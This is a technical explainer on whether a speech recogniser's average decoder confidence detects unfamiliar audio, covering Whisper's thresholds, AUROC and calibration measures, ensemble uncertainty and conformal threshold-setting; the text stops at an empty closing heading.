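# Decoder confidence as a signal of out-of-distribution audio in speech models: thresholds, false alarms and misses

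## What is a confidence score, and what counts as unfamiliar audio?

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Most recent recognisers use a neural network that writes the transcript in small pieces and assigns a probability to each piece. Engineers often average those probabilities over an utterance and treat a low average as a warning that the recording is unlike the network's training audio, perhaps because it was made on a noisy street or is in a language missing from the training set. The average is appealing largely because it takes little extra computation once the transcript has been produced. However, it may not measure unfamiliarity, because the probabilities describe how likely each piece of text is, not how closely the recording resembles the training audio.

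### From audio to one number

Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, is a typical case. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a network in two parts. An encoder converts a 30-second stretch of audio into a series of vectors. A decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder uses the encoder's output and the tokens already written to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A decoder that uses its own earlier output in this way is called autoregressive.

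The raw scores can be any numbers. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. In the notation of Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, $\mathbf{s}_t$ holds the raw scores at step $t$, and the token $y_t$ that the decoder writes there receives

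$$p_t = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{s}_t[y_t])}{\sum_{v} \exp(\mathbf{s}_t[v])}$$

Token confidence is the probability that the softmax assigns to the token the decoder outputs. If the vocabulary contained only "there", "their" and "they're", with raw scores of 5, 3 and 1, the softmax would give them probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The probabilities add up to one whatever the audio contains.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) defines the probability of a whole transcript as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the audio and the tokens before it. Software adds the logarithms of these probabilities instead, because a long product of numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to represent accurately.

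As a score, the sum has a defect. Every extra token makes it worse. Twenty tokens at 0.98 each have log probabilities that add up to −0.40, and two hundred such tokens add up to −4.04, though no token in the longer transcript is any less probable. Malinin and Gales therefore divide their uncertainty measures by length before they compare sequences, and the usual confidence score does the same:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t, \qquad c = \exp(\bar{\ell})$$

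Here $T$ is the number of tokens. Mean confidence is this average, either left as a log probability ($\bar{\ell}$) or converted back to a probability ($c$), which is the geometric mean of the token confidences. OpenAI's API reference page *Create transcription* lists the log version for Whisper as avg_logprob, beside a separate no-speech probability. Implementations differ slightly. For example, a third-party copy of Whisper's decoding code on Hugging Face, *sovits5.0 / whisper /decoding.py*, divides the sum by $T + 1$ to count the token that ends the transcript.

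Some researchers average the probabilities themselves, and others take the minimum. *Beyond WER* (2025), a study of Whisper across languages, uses the average and calls it confidence. The choice matters, as the short transcripts in the table show. The last row uses the token log probabilities that OpenAI published for its gpt-4o-transcribe model on a sample sentence about a sore knee.

| Transcript | Average log probability | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
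|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 9 tokens at 0.98, one at 0.05 | −0.318 | 0.73 | 0.887 | 0.05 |
| 39 tokens at 0.98, one at 0.05 | −0.095 | 0.91 | 0.957 | 0.05 |
| OpenAI's 16-token sample | −0.105 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

In the ten-token transcript with one bad token, the arithmetic mean of 0.887 suggests high confidence, the geometric mean of 0.73 suggests some doubt, and the minimum of 0.05 is the bad token's own probability. If that probability fell to 0.0001, the arithmetic mean would barely change, to 0.882, while the geometric mean would drop to 0.39. But a longer transcript dilutes the effect of one bad token on the geometric mean. With one token at 0.05 in a forty-token transcript, the geometric mean is 0.91, slightly higher than for OpenAI's unremarkable sample. The geometric mean also can't distinguish one garbled word from mild doubt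 throughout, because ten tokens at 0.73 each would score the same as nine good tokens and one very bad one.

There is some evidence on which summary works best, though only for single words. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (Oneață, Caranica and colleagues, 2021) combined the log probabilities of each word's tokens by sum, minimum and average, and tested how well each picked out wrong words in four collections of speech. Averaging did significantly worse than the other two, apparently because words with more tokens are more often wrong and averaging removes the effect of length. The differences were small. On clean audiobooks, averaging scored 80.9% and the other two about 82.4%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a transcription system for lectures and interviews, also found the minimum and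 the sum better than the mean for Whisper's words. Neither result shows which summary works best for a whole utterance from an unfamiliar source, where noise may slightly lower the probabilities of many tokens.

A low token confidence doesn't always mean that the decoder got the sound wrong. *Pisets* points out that Whisper can write the spoken word "cat" in several ways, with or without a capital or split into two tokens, and the word's probability is spread among them. Jia and Van hamme describe another cause, beam search, which many recognisers use. It keeps several candidate transcripts and picks the one with the best total score, so the chosen transcript may contain a token that ranked second or third at its step. A token of rank $r$ can have a probability of at most $1/r$, so a correct token of rank two never scores above 0.5.

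Omitted words contribute nothing to the average, even if the decoder skips half a sentence, because they have no tokens and therefore no confidence values. Jia and Van hamme exclude such deletions from their experiments for this reason.

### What makes audio out-of-distribution

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the task as finding test samples from a distribution other than the training distribution. It leaves the definition of "distribution" to each application, and speech can differ from the training data in many ways.

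Noise and channel cover everything that affects the sound between the speaker's mouth and the file, including background sound, the room, the microphone and a telephone line. Libri-Adapt, one of Jia and Van hamme's test sets, isolates this kind of change by keeping the same transcripts from an audiobook collection while varying the recordings across six microphones and four noise conditions. Accent and speaking style can change even when the recording is clean. For example, someone reading a prepared text uses different rhythms and words from two friends talking on the phone. Topic and vocabulary can also change on their own. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue systems, includes a test set of clean, high-quality read speech from the Wall Street Journal that is outside the system's domain. Audio can also be unfamiliar because it is in a language missing from the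 training data or because it contains no speech, such as music or the sound of an empty room.

These changes usually occur together. Jia and Van hamme trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech, a large public collection of read audiobooks. They measured its word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. This rate can exceed 100% because a decoder can insert any number of words. It was 4.6% on LibriSpeech's clean test set and 45.8% on Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection, even though they used only Common Voice speakers with US accents. Speakers, equipment and sentences all differed between the two collections, so we can't attribute the higher error rate to any one of them from that result alone.

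*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image classifiers, distinguishes covariate shift, where the input looks different but the right label is still available, from semantic shift, where the right label is not among the model's options. In speech, unfamiliar noise, microphones and accents are covariate shifts. Semantic shift is harder to identify, because a decoder that outputs word fragments can spell a name that was not in its training data. The closest examples are speech in an unsupported language and a recording of an engine.

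Whether audio is out-of-distribution depends on what the model was trained on. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English, but they also made English-only versions. The same French clip can therefore be in-distribution for one Whisper model and out-of-distribution for another. Whether silence is unfamiliar also depends on the model. Whisper's training set included segments without speech, which it learned to mark with a special token, whereas a recogniser trained only on audiobook sentences has not learned to do this.

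OpenAI published Whisper and the code to run it, but not the audio it was trained on, so an outside researcher who calls a test set out-of-distribution for Whisper is making an informed guess. Radford and colleagues removed duplicates between their training data and one public benchmark, TED-LIUM 3, because they thought the risk of overlap was high.

There is no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar audio. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test images step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. They found no principled way to decide at which step the images became out-of-distribution. Traffic noise that grows one decibel at a time raises the same problem.

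### Unfamiliar audio and wrong transcripts

Whether audio is unfamiliar and whether its transcript is wrong are different questions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) stated them separately in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which made softmax probabilities the standard baseline for both. Later work has often conflated them. The table shows the four combinations for a recogniser trained on English audiobooks, with the score a user would want in each.

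| Audio | Transcript | Example | Wanted score, to detect unfamiliar audio | Wanted score, to detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | A clearly read sentence from a novel | High | High |
| Familiar | Wrong | The same reader, with a rare surname misspelt | High | Low |
| Unfamiliar | Right | A short, plain sentence over the telephone | Low | High |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | French speech written out as English words | Low | Low |

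In the two middle rows, no single number can meet both demands, because they conflict. Neither case is rare. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, tested an audiobook recogniser on familiar audio and found at least one error in 31.4% of utterances. On telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, the figure was 82.7%, so about one unfamiliar utterance in six had a perfect transcript.

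Hendrycks and Gimpel give an example of the third row, where the audio is different but the network's answers are about as good as before. Their network labels short slices of English speech with their sounds. It does not write a transcript token by token, so it is only loosely comparable to Whisper. When they mixed in street, restaurant, train and other noise, the error rate rose only from 29.69% to 30.43%. They concluded that because accuracy had dropped so little, the softmax probabilities alone gave no useful detection.

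A decoder's confidence score measures how widely its probability is spread over competing tokens. This is the speech version of a question that Li, Lu and colleagues pose about image classifiers: "Is the model uncertain about which ID label to assign?", where ID means in-distribution. The spread bears directly on transcription errors but only indirectly on unfamiliar audio, when the strangeness of the sound makes several tokens plausible at once. The score therefore has a fair chance of working for the cases in the first and last rows. It can also flag a familiar clip with a wrong transcript, which is a success if the goal is to find errors but a false alarm if the goal is to find unfamiliar audio. It cannot flag unfamiliar speech that the decoder transcribes correctly and with high probability, or overconfident errors, which are errors that received a high probability, whatever the source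 of the audio.

Guérin and colleagues argue that users care about errors, and that detectors should be tested directly on how well they catch them. This seems right for someone who only wants good transcripts, since flagging a correct transcript of a telephone call wastes a good result. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue instead that an unusual input may matter even when the network handles it correctly. A team deciding what recordings to collect next would agree. Unlike most image labels, a transcript can be slightly wrong, so anyone who measures errors per utterance must first decide how many wrong words count as an error.

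### Measuring a detector

A detector flags every clip whose confidence score falls below a threshold. A false alarm is a familiar clip that it flags, and a miss is an out-of-distribution clip that it doesn't flag. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar clips that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of out-of-distribution clips that it doesn't.

Suppose five familiar clips score 0.96, 0.93, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.70, and five out-of-distribution clips score 0.91, 0.78, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.55. Flagging clips that score below a threshold of 0.80 produces one false alarm (0.70) and one miss (0.91), so both error rates are 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.92 removes the miss but increases the false alarms to three in five. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm and miss rates are equal, here 20%.

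AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution clip looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. In the example, this is true for 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar audio is. If ten clips in a thousand are unfamiliar, a detector with a 20% miss rate and a 20% false-alarm rate correctly flags eight of them and wrongly flags 198 familiar clips.

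Calibration is a separate property. It asks whether stated confidence agrees with the share of correct results, so that tokens at 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts $N$ results into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A confidence score can rank transcripts well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose six of ten clips have correct transcripts that all score 0.99, and the other four have wrong transcripts that all score 0.95. A threshold of 0.97 separates right from wrong perfectly, but the ECE, with one bin for each score, is 38.6% because the wrong transcripts score so high. If all ten clips scored 0.6 instead, calibration would be perfect, but the score couldn't distinguish right from wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that EER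 and measures of area depend only on the order of the scores, not on their absolute values. A low ECE can also hide poor calibration in part of the score range. Jia and Van hamme report an ECE of 1.75% for softmax token confidence on familiar audiobooks, with a gap of 20.04% in the worst bin.

The same measures can be used for different detection tasks, and in speech research the task is usually to detect wrong words or wrong transcripts. Li, Zhang and colleagues give an EER of 36.59% for softmax scores on Switchboard utterances, which measures how badly the score separates perfect transcripts from imperfect ones. It is not an error rate for detecting telephone speech, because every clip in the test set is telephone speech and there is no familiar audio on which to raise a false alarm. (Their "AUC" is the area under the precision-recall curve, not AUROC.) Oneață and colleagues report AUROCs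 for detecting wrong words, and warn against comparing their results across collections. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) labels single tokens as correct or incorrect, and calls an incorrect token overconfident if its confidence is 0.7 or above.

Confidence scores are also used to detect hallucination, which is fluent text with no basis in the audio. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a classifier to detect it from Whisper's average log probability, its no-speech probability and a measure of repetition. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 23.6%. This is a poor result for detecting hallucination, and it does not show how well the same measures would detect unfamiliar audio. Malinin and Gales test the detection of errors and of out-of-domain input in separate experiments. Measuring an error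 rate for detecting out-of-distribution audio requires the second kind of test, with familiar and unfamiliar clips pooled together and each clip labeled by source.

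## How well does mean confidence separate unfamiliar audio from familiar audio?

Mean confidence can separate unfamiliar clips from familiar ones almost perfectly when the audio changes greatly, such as from audiobooks to meetings or from English to French. The strongest figures come from two papers, published in 2016 and 2020, which tested models that were small by today's standards and trained on a single collection of English speech. Mean confidence did much worse on subtler changes, and the older results may not carry over to recognisers trained on far more varied audio.

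### Noise and Chinese speech on a phone recogniser

In the earlier test, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a recurrent neural network on TIMIT, a collection of recordings of people reading English sentences. The network learned to label speech with phones, the individual sounds that make up words. For unfamiliar audio, they used TIMIT clips mixed with eight kinds of background noise, and a collection of Chinese speech. In the noisy clips, the speech was about 5 decibels louder than the noise on average, so a person could still hear the speakers clearly.

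The softmax probabilities became useful only after a change in how they were computed. The network had been trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network makes a prediction for every short slice of audio instead of for every token. Speech contains many more slices than phones, so CTC adds a "blank" symbol for slices that need no new label. After training, each phone gets a brief spike of probability, and the blank gets nearly all the probability the rest of the time. This happens with both familiar and unfamiliar audio, so the confident blanks hide any difference between them.

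Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore left the blank's raw score out of the softmax. This is the same as rescaling the probability $p_k$ of each phone $k$:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_{\text{blank}}}$$

Suppose in one slice of clean speech the blank gets 0.98, one phone gets 0.018 and all the others share 0.002. In a noisy slice, the blank still gets 0.98, but three phones get 0.008, 0.006 and 0.006. The highest probability is 0.98 in both slices. If the blank is removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the highest is 0.90 for the clean slice and 0.40 for the noisy one.

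With this change, the AUROC was 98% for car and restaurant noise, 99% for airport noise and 100%, after rounding, for the other five noise types. It was only 85% for Chinese speech, although the network had been trained only on English, possibly because many Chinese sounds are similar enough to an English phone for the network to pick one with moderate confidence. The average probability on Chinese speech was 64%, higher than on any of the noisy English.

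An autoregressive decoder like Whisper's has no blank symbol, but some of its tokens may dilute the average in a similar way. For example, the earlier pieces of a long word may make its last piece almost certain, whatever the audio sounds like. Malinin and Gales note that near the start of a sequence, a token's uncertainty depends more on the input, while near the end it depends more on the preceding text.

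### Meetings and French on audiobook recognisers

The models that Malinin and Gales tested in 2020 are closer to Whisper, because they write a transcript token by token. They trained the same network six times on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of audiobooks, with different random starting weights and a different order of training clips each time. At each step, they averaged the six models' probabilities for every possible token. A group of models combined in this way is an ensemble. Their score for an utterance was the mean confidence of the best transcript, as a log probability with the sign reversed so that a higher number meant more uncertainty:

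$$u = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\left(\frac{1}{6}\sum_{m=1}^{6}p_t^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $p_t^{(m)}$ is the probability that model $m$ gave to token $t$, so the score uses the ensemble's probabilities instead of a single model's.

The familiar audio was LibriSpeech's clean test set. The comparison sets were LibriSpeech's harder test set (test-other), English meetings from the AMI collection, and French sentences from Common Voice. The table gives the AUROC for mean confidence and two alternatives, entropy and disagreement. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the whole vocabulary at each step, and disagreement measures how much the six models differ from one another.

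| Audio compared with clean audiobooks | Mean confidence | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder audiobooks (test-other) | 75.5% | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| English meetings (AMI) | 97.6% | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| French sentences (Common Voice) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, these figures would correspond to equal error rates for mean confidence of about 31% for the harder audiobooks, 8% for the meetings and 3% for the French. Real confidence scores bunch up near the top of their range, so the true error rates would differ somewhat.

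Dividing by length helped most on the AMI meetings. In a version of the score that used 20 candidate transcripts instead of one, the AUROC on AMI was 97.9% with the division and 89.8% without it. AMI utterances average 7.1 words, compared with 20.1 in the clean audiobooks, so their undivided totals can suggest high confidence even when confidence in every token is low. On test-other, where utterances are nearly as long as in the clean set, the division raised the AUROC by less than three percentage points.

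Malinin and Gales offer two reasons why confidence works so well as a signal in speech models. First, a recording normally has a single correct transcript, so a recogniser trained well on that kind of audio can put nearly all its probability on one token at each step, and any drop in confidence is easy to detect. Second, a recording contains the speaker's voice, the room, the background noise and the language as well as the words, and a mismatch with the training data in any of these can lower the decoder's confidence. Text has none of these extra cues, and the same kind of score failed badly when they gave their translation models sentences in the wrong language.

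### Why disagreement added little

An ensemble offers a possible advantage over one model, because it can distinguish two causes of uncertainty. A sound may be ambiguous in itself, which Malinin and Gales call data uncertainty. Or the models may not have learned enough about this kind of audio, which they call knowledge uncertainty. They estimate knowledge uncertainty by subtracting the average entropy of the individual models from the entropy of the ensemble:

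$$I = H\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}P_m\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[P_m]$$

Here $P_m$ is model $m$'s distribution over the next token, $M$ is the number of models, and the entropy $H$ is zero when one token has all the probability.

Suppose an ensemble of two models must choose between "bat" and "pat". If both models give each word a probability of 0.5, so does the ensemble. All the entropies are 0.69, so $I$ is zero, and the sound is ambiguous to both models. If one model gives "bat" 0.99 and the other gives "pat" 0.99, the ensemble still gives each word 0.5, but each model's own entropy is only about 0.06. $I$ is then about 0.64 because training has led the models to conflicting answers.

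Subtracting data uncertainty helps in translation, where a familiar sentence can have many good translations and therefore high entropy. In speech recognition, familiar audio produces very little data uncertainty, so there's little to subtract. Mean confidence did slightly better than disagreement on the meetings and slightly worse on the other two sets.

The second case in the example also shows why the ensemble's results may overstate how well confidence works for most users, who run a single recogniser. Each model alone is 99% confident, but the models disagree, so averaging them lowers the highest probability to 0.5. Malinin and Gales give no AUROC for a single model, even in their appendices.

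The closest result to a single model's comes from an ensemble built from six stages of one training run, which takes much less computation than training six times. With 20 candidate transcripts, its AUROC was 74.7% on test-other, 96.0% on the meetings and 99.5% on French, compared with 76.3%, 97.9% and 99.7% for the six separately trained models. The small drop is encouraging, since models from one run should disagree less. But single models had an average word error rate of 78.7% on the meetings, with large variation between them, compared with 54.0% for the ensemble from one run. A single model's AUROC on the meetings could therefore be noticeably lower.

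### Unfamiliar or only difficult?

A decoder's confidence can drop because audio is unfamiliar or because it is hard to transcribe, and in these results the unfamiliar audio was also harder to transcribe. The full ensemble's word error rate was 4.2% on the clean audiobooks, 11.3% on test-other and 50.4% on the meetings. The score was better at detecting the meetings, which had the highest error rate, than test-other.

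Malinin and Gales also tested whether mean confidence could find bad transcripts within one source. They replaced the ensemble's transcripts with correct ones, starting with the least confident, and measured how fast the error rate fell. On a scale where a random order scores 0% and a perfect order scores 100%, mean confidence scored 65.9% on the clean audiobooks, 71.7% on test-other and 66.8% on the meetings. The clips in each test came from the same collection, so mean confidence was responding to difficulty.

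This makes the result on test-other hard to interpret. Yeo, Kim and colleagues (2026) also train on LibriSpeech's 960 hours in *Decoding Strategies for Diffusion-Based ASR*, but they treat test-other as in-domain. Their choice seems better because the 960 hours include harder recordings of the same kind. If test-other is familiar audio, the AUROC of 75.5% shows how easily the score raises false alarms on readers who are hard to transcribe.

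The Hendrycks and Gimpel network whose error rate barely rose in noise helps separate the two explanations. It was a simpler network that took in 11 slices of audio and predicted the phone in the middle one. If the softmax score responded only to difficulty, it should have performed close to chance on this network, whereas if it responded directly to unfamiliar sound, it should have worked as well as before.

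| Unfamiliar audio | AUROC, recurrent network (noise more than doubled its errors) | AUROC, simpler network (noise hardly changed its errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Airport noise | 99% | 75% |
| Many voices ("babble") | 100% | 94% |
| Car noise | 98% | 70% |
| Exhibition hall noise | 100% | 91% |
| Restaurant noise | 98% | 68% |
| Street noise | 100% | 89% |
| Subway noise | 100% | 76% |
| Train noise | 100% | 80% |
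| Chinese speech | 85% | 79% |

The average AUROC on the simpler network fell in between, at 80%. That is well above guessing, though Hendrycks and Gimpel dismissed it as not useful. Noise probably lowered the top phone's probability in many cases without changing which phone ranked first. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks also differed in design and the paper doesn't give a separate error rate for each type of noise.

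They then trained a small extra network to tell clean speech from speech with artificial hiss and rumble, using the main network's internal layers, including its attempt to reconstruct the input. The extra network reached an average AUROC of 97% on the same realistic noises and Chinese speech, which were not in its training data. The main network therefore contained clear evidence that the audio was unusual, but much of that evidence was missing from the softmax probabilities. The softmax confidence score seems to respond to unfamiliar audio mainly when the audio makes the label harder to choose.

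### Larger and more recent models

There are two reasons to expect lower figures from a recogniser like Whisper. First, French is familiar to Whisper's multilingual versions, and meetings and street noise probably are too, so the changes that were easiest to detect no longer count as unfamiliar audio. The audio that is still unfamiliar may often be closer to the training data than French was to English audiobooks. Second, a better recogniser makes fewer mistakes on unusual audio. If confidence falls mostly when audio is hard to transcribe, it should fall less when the recogniser transcribes unusual audio well, although Whisper still makes some confident errors in noise.

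Yeo and colleagues provide recent evidence on how confidence changes between sources. They combined Whisper's English-only encoder with a large diffusion language model and trained the system on LibriSpeech. A diffusion decoder can fill positions in any order. It starts with a row of empty positions, predicts a token for each, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and repeats the process for the rest. To collect confidence figures, they had the decoder fill one position at a time, always choosing the most confident prediction.

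| Test set | Relation to the training audio | Word error rate | Tokens at 0.90 or above | Tokens at 0.99 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | In-domain | 3.0% | 94.8% | 83.0% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | In-domain | 6.3% | 89.2% | 70.4% |
| TED-LIUM 3 (prepared talks) | Out-of-domain | 11.0% | 93.8% | 78.0% |
| AMI (meetings) | Out-of-domain | 25.8% | 76.3% | 40.4% |

The meetings again stood out, especially at the strictest cut-off, where their share of high-confidence tokens was less than half that of the clean audiobooks. But the talks had more high-confidence tokens than the difficult audiobooks (test-other), even though the talks were out-of-domain and had a higher word error rate. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging most of the difficult audiobooks would probably miss most of the talks too.

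Neither unfamiliarity nor difficulty explains that order. The measurements may partly explain it, because the confidence figures cover at most the first 32 tokens of each utterance, while the error rates cover all of it. Omitted words also count only towards the error rate. Within each LibriSpeech test set, however, confidence tended to be lower on harder utterances. The rank correlation between an utterance's word error rate and the total negative log probability of its tokens was 0.63 on test-clean and 0.67 on test-other, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

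These figures can't be converted into an AUROC because they pool tokens from all the utterances in a test set. "Out-of-domain" is also relative here, since the encoder came from Whisper and had already learned from a much wider range of English than LibriSpeech. A diffusion decoder that always fills in the position where it is most confident, often with text on both sides, may also produce higher probabilities than a decoder that generates text from left to right.

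In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) tested four audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, on five sets of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. They told the models to give the letter of their answer first, so the highest probability at the first token directly measured confidence in the choice. This probability separated wrong answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of 74.0%. Asking each question ten times and measuring how much the answers varied took far more computation but reached only 70.8%.

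The individual results behind the mean range from 51.0% for one model on one question set to 86.0% for another. They measure how well errors were detected, not how well unfamiliar recordings were detected.

When Grace and Wang removed the answer options, the models had to write their own answers, which made scores for the whole answer relevant. One such score was perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric-mean confidence. Its AUROC for detecting errors averaged 68.0% across the 16 combinations of model and question set. The entropy of the least certain token did slightly better, at 69.4%, as did a measure of how much ten sampled answers varied in meaning, at 69.7%.

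Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) reported less favourable results for token probabilities in *Walking Through Uncertainty*. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the average negative log probability per token, which is closely related to mean confidence. On general questions about audio, this usually did worse than measuring how much the answers varied in meaning or asking the model whether its own answer was correct. On questions that were designed to provoke hallucinations or had no valid answer, the best method depended on the model and the question set.

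The two papers measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. A first-token probability reflects only uncertainty about which answer to choose, while an average over the whole answer also reflects uncertainty about how to word it. A transcript allows less freedom of wording, so wording uncertainty should affect the average less in speech recognition.

Grace and Wang also removed the audio entirely, leaving the models with only the question and the options. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 39.9%, and average entropy at the first token rose from about 0.058 to 0.074. Their entropy scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means an even spread of probability over the entire vocabulary. An even split between four options would score only about 0.12, assuming a vocabulary of around 150,000 tokens. The models were therefore less certain without a recording, but on average still well short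 of complete indecision between the options. Their confidence also predicted errors less well, as the AUROC of the first-token probability fell by 10.8 percentage points to about 63%. The wording of the questions and options was evidently enough to support many of the answers and some of the models' confidence in them.

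## How is the threshold chosen?

Whisper's software has a default threshold for mean confidence, set at an average log probability of −1, which is a geometric mean probability of about 0.37. Radford and colleagues introduced it to keep the transcription of long recordings from going wrong, and they did not test it as a detector of unfamiliar audio. Other developers have copied it along with Whisper's other defaults, as in expertspec's *Source code for expert.data.annotation.transcribe*. Anyone who wants to flag unfamiliar audio has to find a threshold for that purpose, and the methods for finding one differ mainly in the data they require.

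### Whisper's two rules

Whisper transcribes a long recording in 30-second windows. For each window, the decoder first writes a transcript at temperature 0, using beam search with five candidates. The software rejects the transcript if its average log probability is below −1, or if gzip compresses it by a factor of more than 2.4, which happens when the text is very repetitive. After each rejection, the decoder tries again at a higher temperature, going from 0.2 to 0.4 and so on up to 1.0.

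When the temperature is above zero, the decoder divides the raw scores by it before the softmax, then picks each token at random according to the resulting probabilities. With the earlier vocabulary of "there", "their" and "they're", and raw scores of 5, 3 and 1, the decoder would pick something other than "there" about once in 22,000 tries at temperature 0.2, and 13% of the time at 1.0. This randomness gives the decoder a chance to get out of a loop. The separate test for repetition matters because a decoder that has written the same phrase five times may give the sixth a very high probability, so its average confidence can still be high.

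A low average therefore makes Whisper try again rather than issue a warning. According to documentation on Mintlify, it retries until a transcript passes or it has tried every temperature. If none passes, Whisper keeps the last attempt unless the silence rule removes it.

The limit of −1 is also very lenient. OpenAI's sample output for a plain sentence about a beach has an average log-probability of −0.286, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.75. In a ten-token transcript with nine tokens at 0.98, the tenth would need a probability below about 0.00005 to pull the average under −1. Low probabilities therefore generally have to be spread across many tokens to trigger the rule. If half the tokens were at 0.98, the other half would have to be at about 0.14.

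The silence rule combines the same limit with the no-speech probability. According to the code comments on Hugging Face, Whisper treats a window as silent only if the no-speech probability is above its threshold, 0.6 by default, and the average log probability is below −1. The table shows what happens after the first attempt when the text isn't repetitive.

| No-speech probability | Average log probability | Result |
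|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.4 | Whisper drops the text as silence |
| 0.90 | −0.3 | Whisper keeps the text |
| 0.10 | −1.4 | The decoder retries at a higher temperature |
| 0.10 | −0.3 | Whisper keeps the text |

In the second row, high decoder confidence overrides a high no-speech probability. Radford and colleagues combined the two scores because the no-speech probability alone did not identify silent windows well enough. The combination protects real speech from deletion, but the silence rule then can't remove text that the decoder invents with high confidence.

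The two rules have interfered with each other in practice. SemanticDiff's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* records a change to OpenAI's code that skipped the retries when a window had a high no-speech probability, even if its only fault was repetition. A later step did not treat such a repetitive window as silent, because its average log-probability was above −1, so the repetitive text could stay in the transcript. A second change, recorded in SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, skipped the retries only if the average was also low.

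Radford and colleagues call these rules heuristics and a workaround for noisy predictions, and they don't explain how they chose −1, 2.4 or 0.6. They report word error rates on seven sets of long recordings as they add one technique at a time. Adding the retry rule to beam search changed none of the rates, and the average stayed at 10.6%. The accompanying text describes each addition as an overall improvement, so either the retries made almost no difference or that row of the table is a copying mistake. Adding the silence rule lowered the average to 10.2%, although one set got slightly worse. These word error rates don't show how often either rule produces a false alarm or a miss.

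### A percentile of familiar scores

One method is to run the recogniser on clips that resemble its training data but weren't part of it, sort their confidence scores and put the threshold at a chosen percentile. A threshold at the 5th percentile should cause false alarms on about 5% of similar audio.

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn held-out scores into guarantees, makes this exact. With $n$ calibration clips and a target false alarm rate of $\alpha$, compute

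$$k = \lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and flag a new clip if its score is below the $k$-th lowest calibration score. With 199 clips and a target of 5%, $k$ is 10. If the new clip is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and only the lowest ten places set off an alarm.

That argument depends on exchangeability, which Ernez, Arnold and colleagues (2023) define in *Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification* as the condition that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. Independent random clips from one source meet this condition. The result also holds only on average across calibration sets. For any one set of 199 clips, the true false alarm rate would usually fall between 2.5% and 8%, and with 999 clips between about 4% and 6%.

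*ConformalGuard* (2026) applies the method to filtering emails and notes that it only picks a point on an existing ranking, so it doesn't improve the ability to tell the two classes apart. According to the paper, if legitimate email changes after calibration, the false alarm rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If that distance were 0.10, a 5% false alarm rate could rise to as much as 15%.

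The percentile method needs no unfamiliar clips, and for the same reason it says nothing about misses. The audiobook ensemble that Malinin and Gales tested gives a sense of how much they can vary. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms on clean audiobooks would produce these miss rates:

| Audio compared with clean audiobooks | AUROC | Estimated miss rate |
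|---|---|---|
| Harder audiobooks (test-other) | 75.5% | 75% |
| English meetings (AMI) | 97.6% | 13% |
| French sentences (Common Voice) | 99.7% | 1% |

The harder audiobooks are probably familiar audio, so the 25% of them that fall below the threshold are better counted as false alarms. That is five times the false alarm rate expected from calibration.

### Equal errors and expected costs

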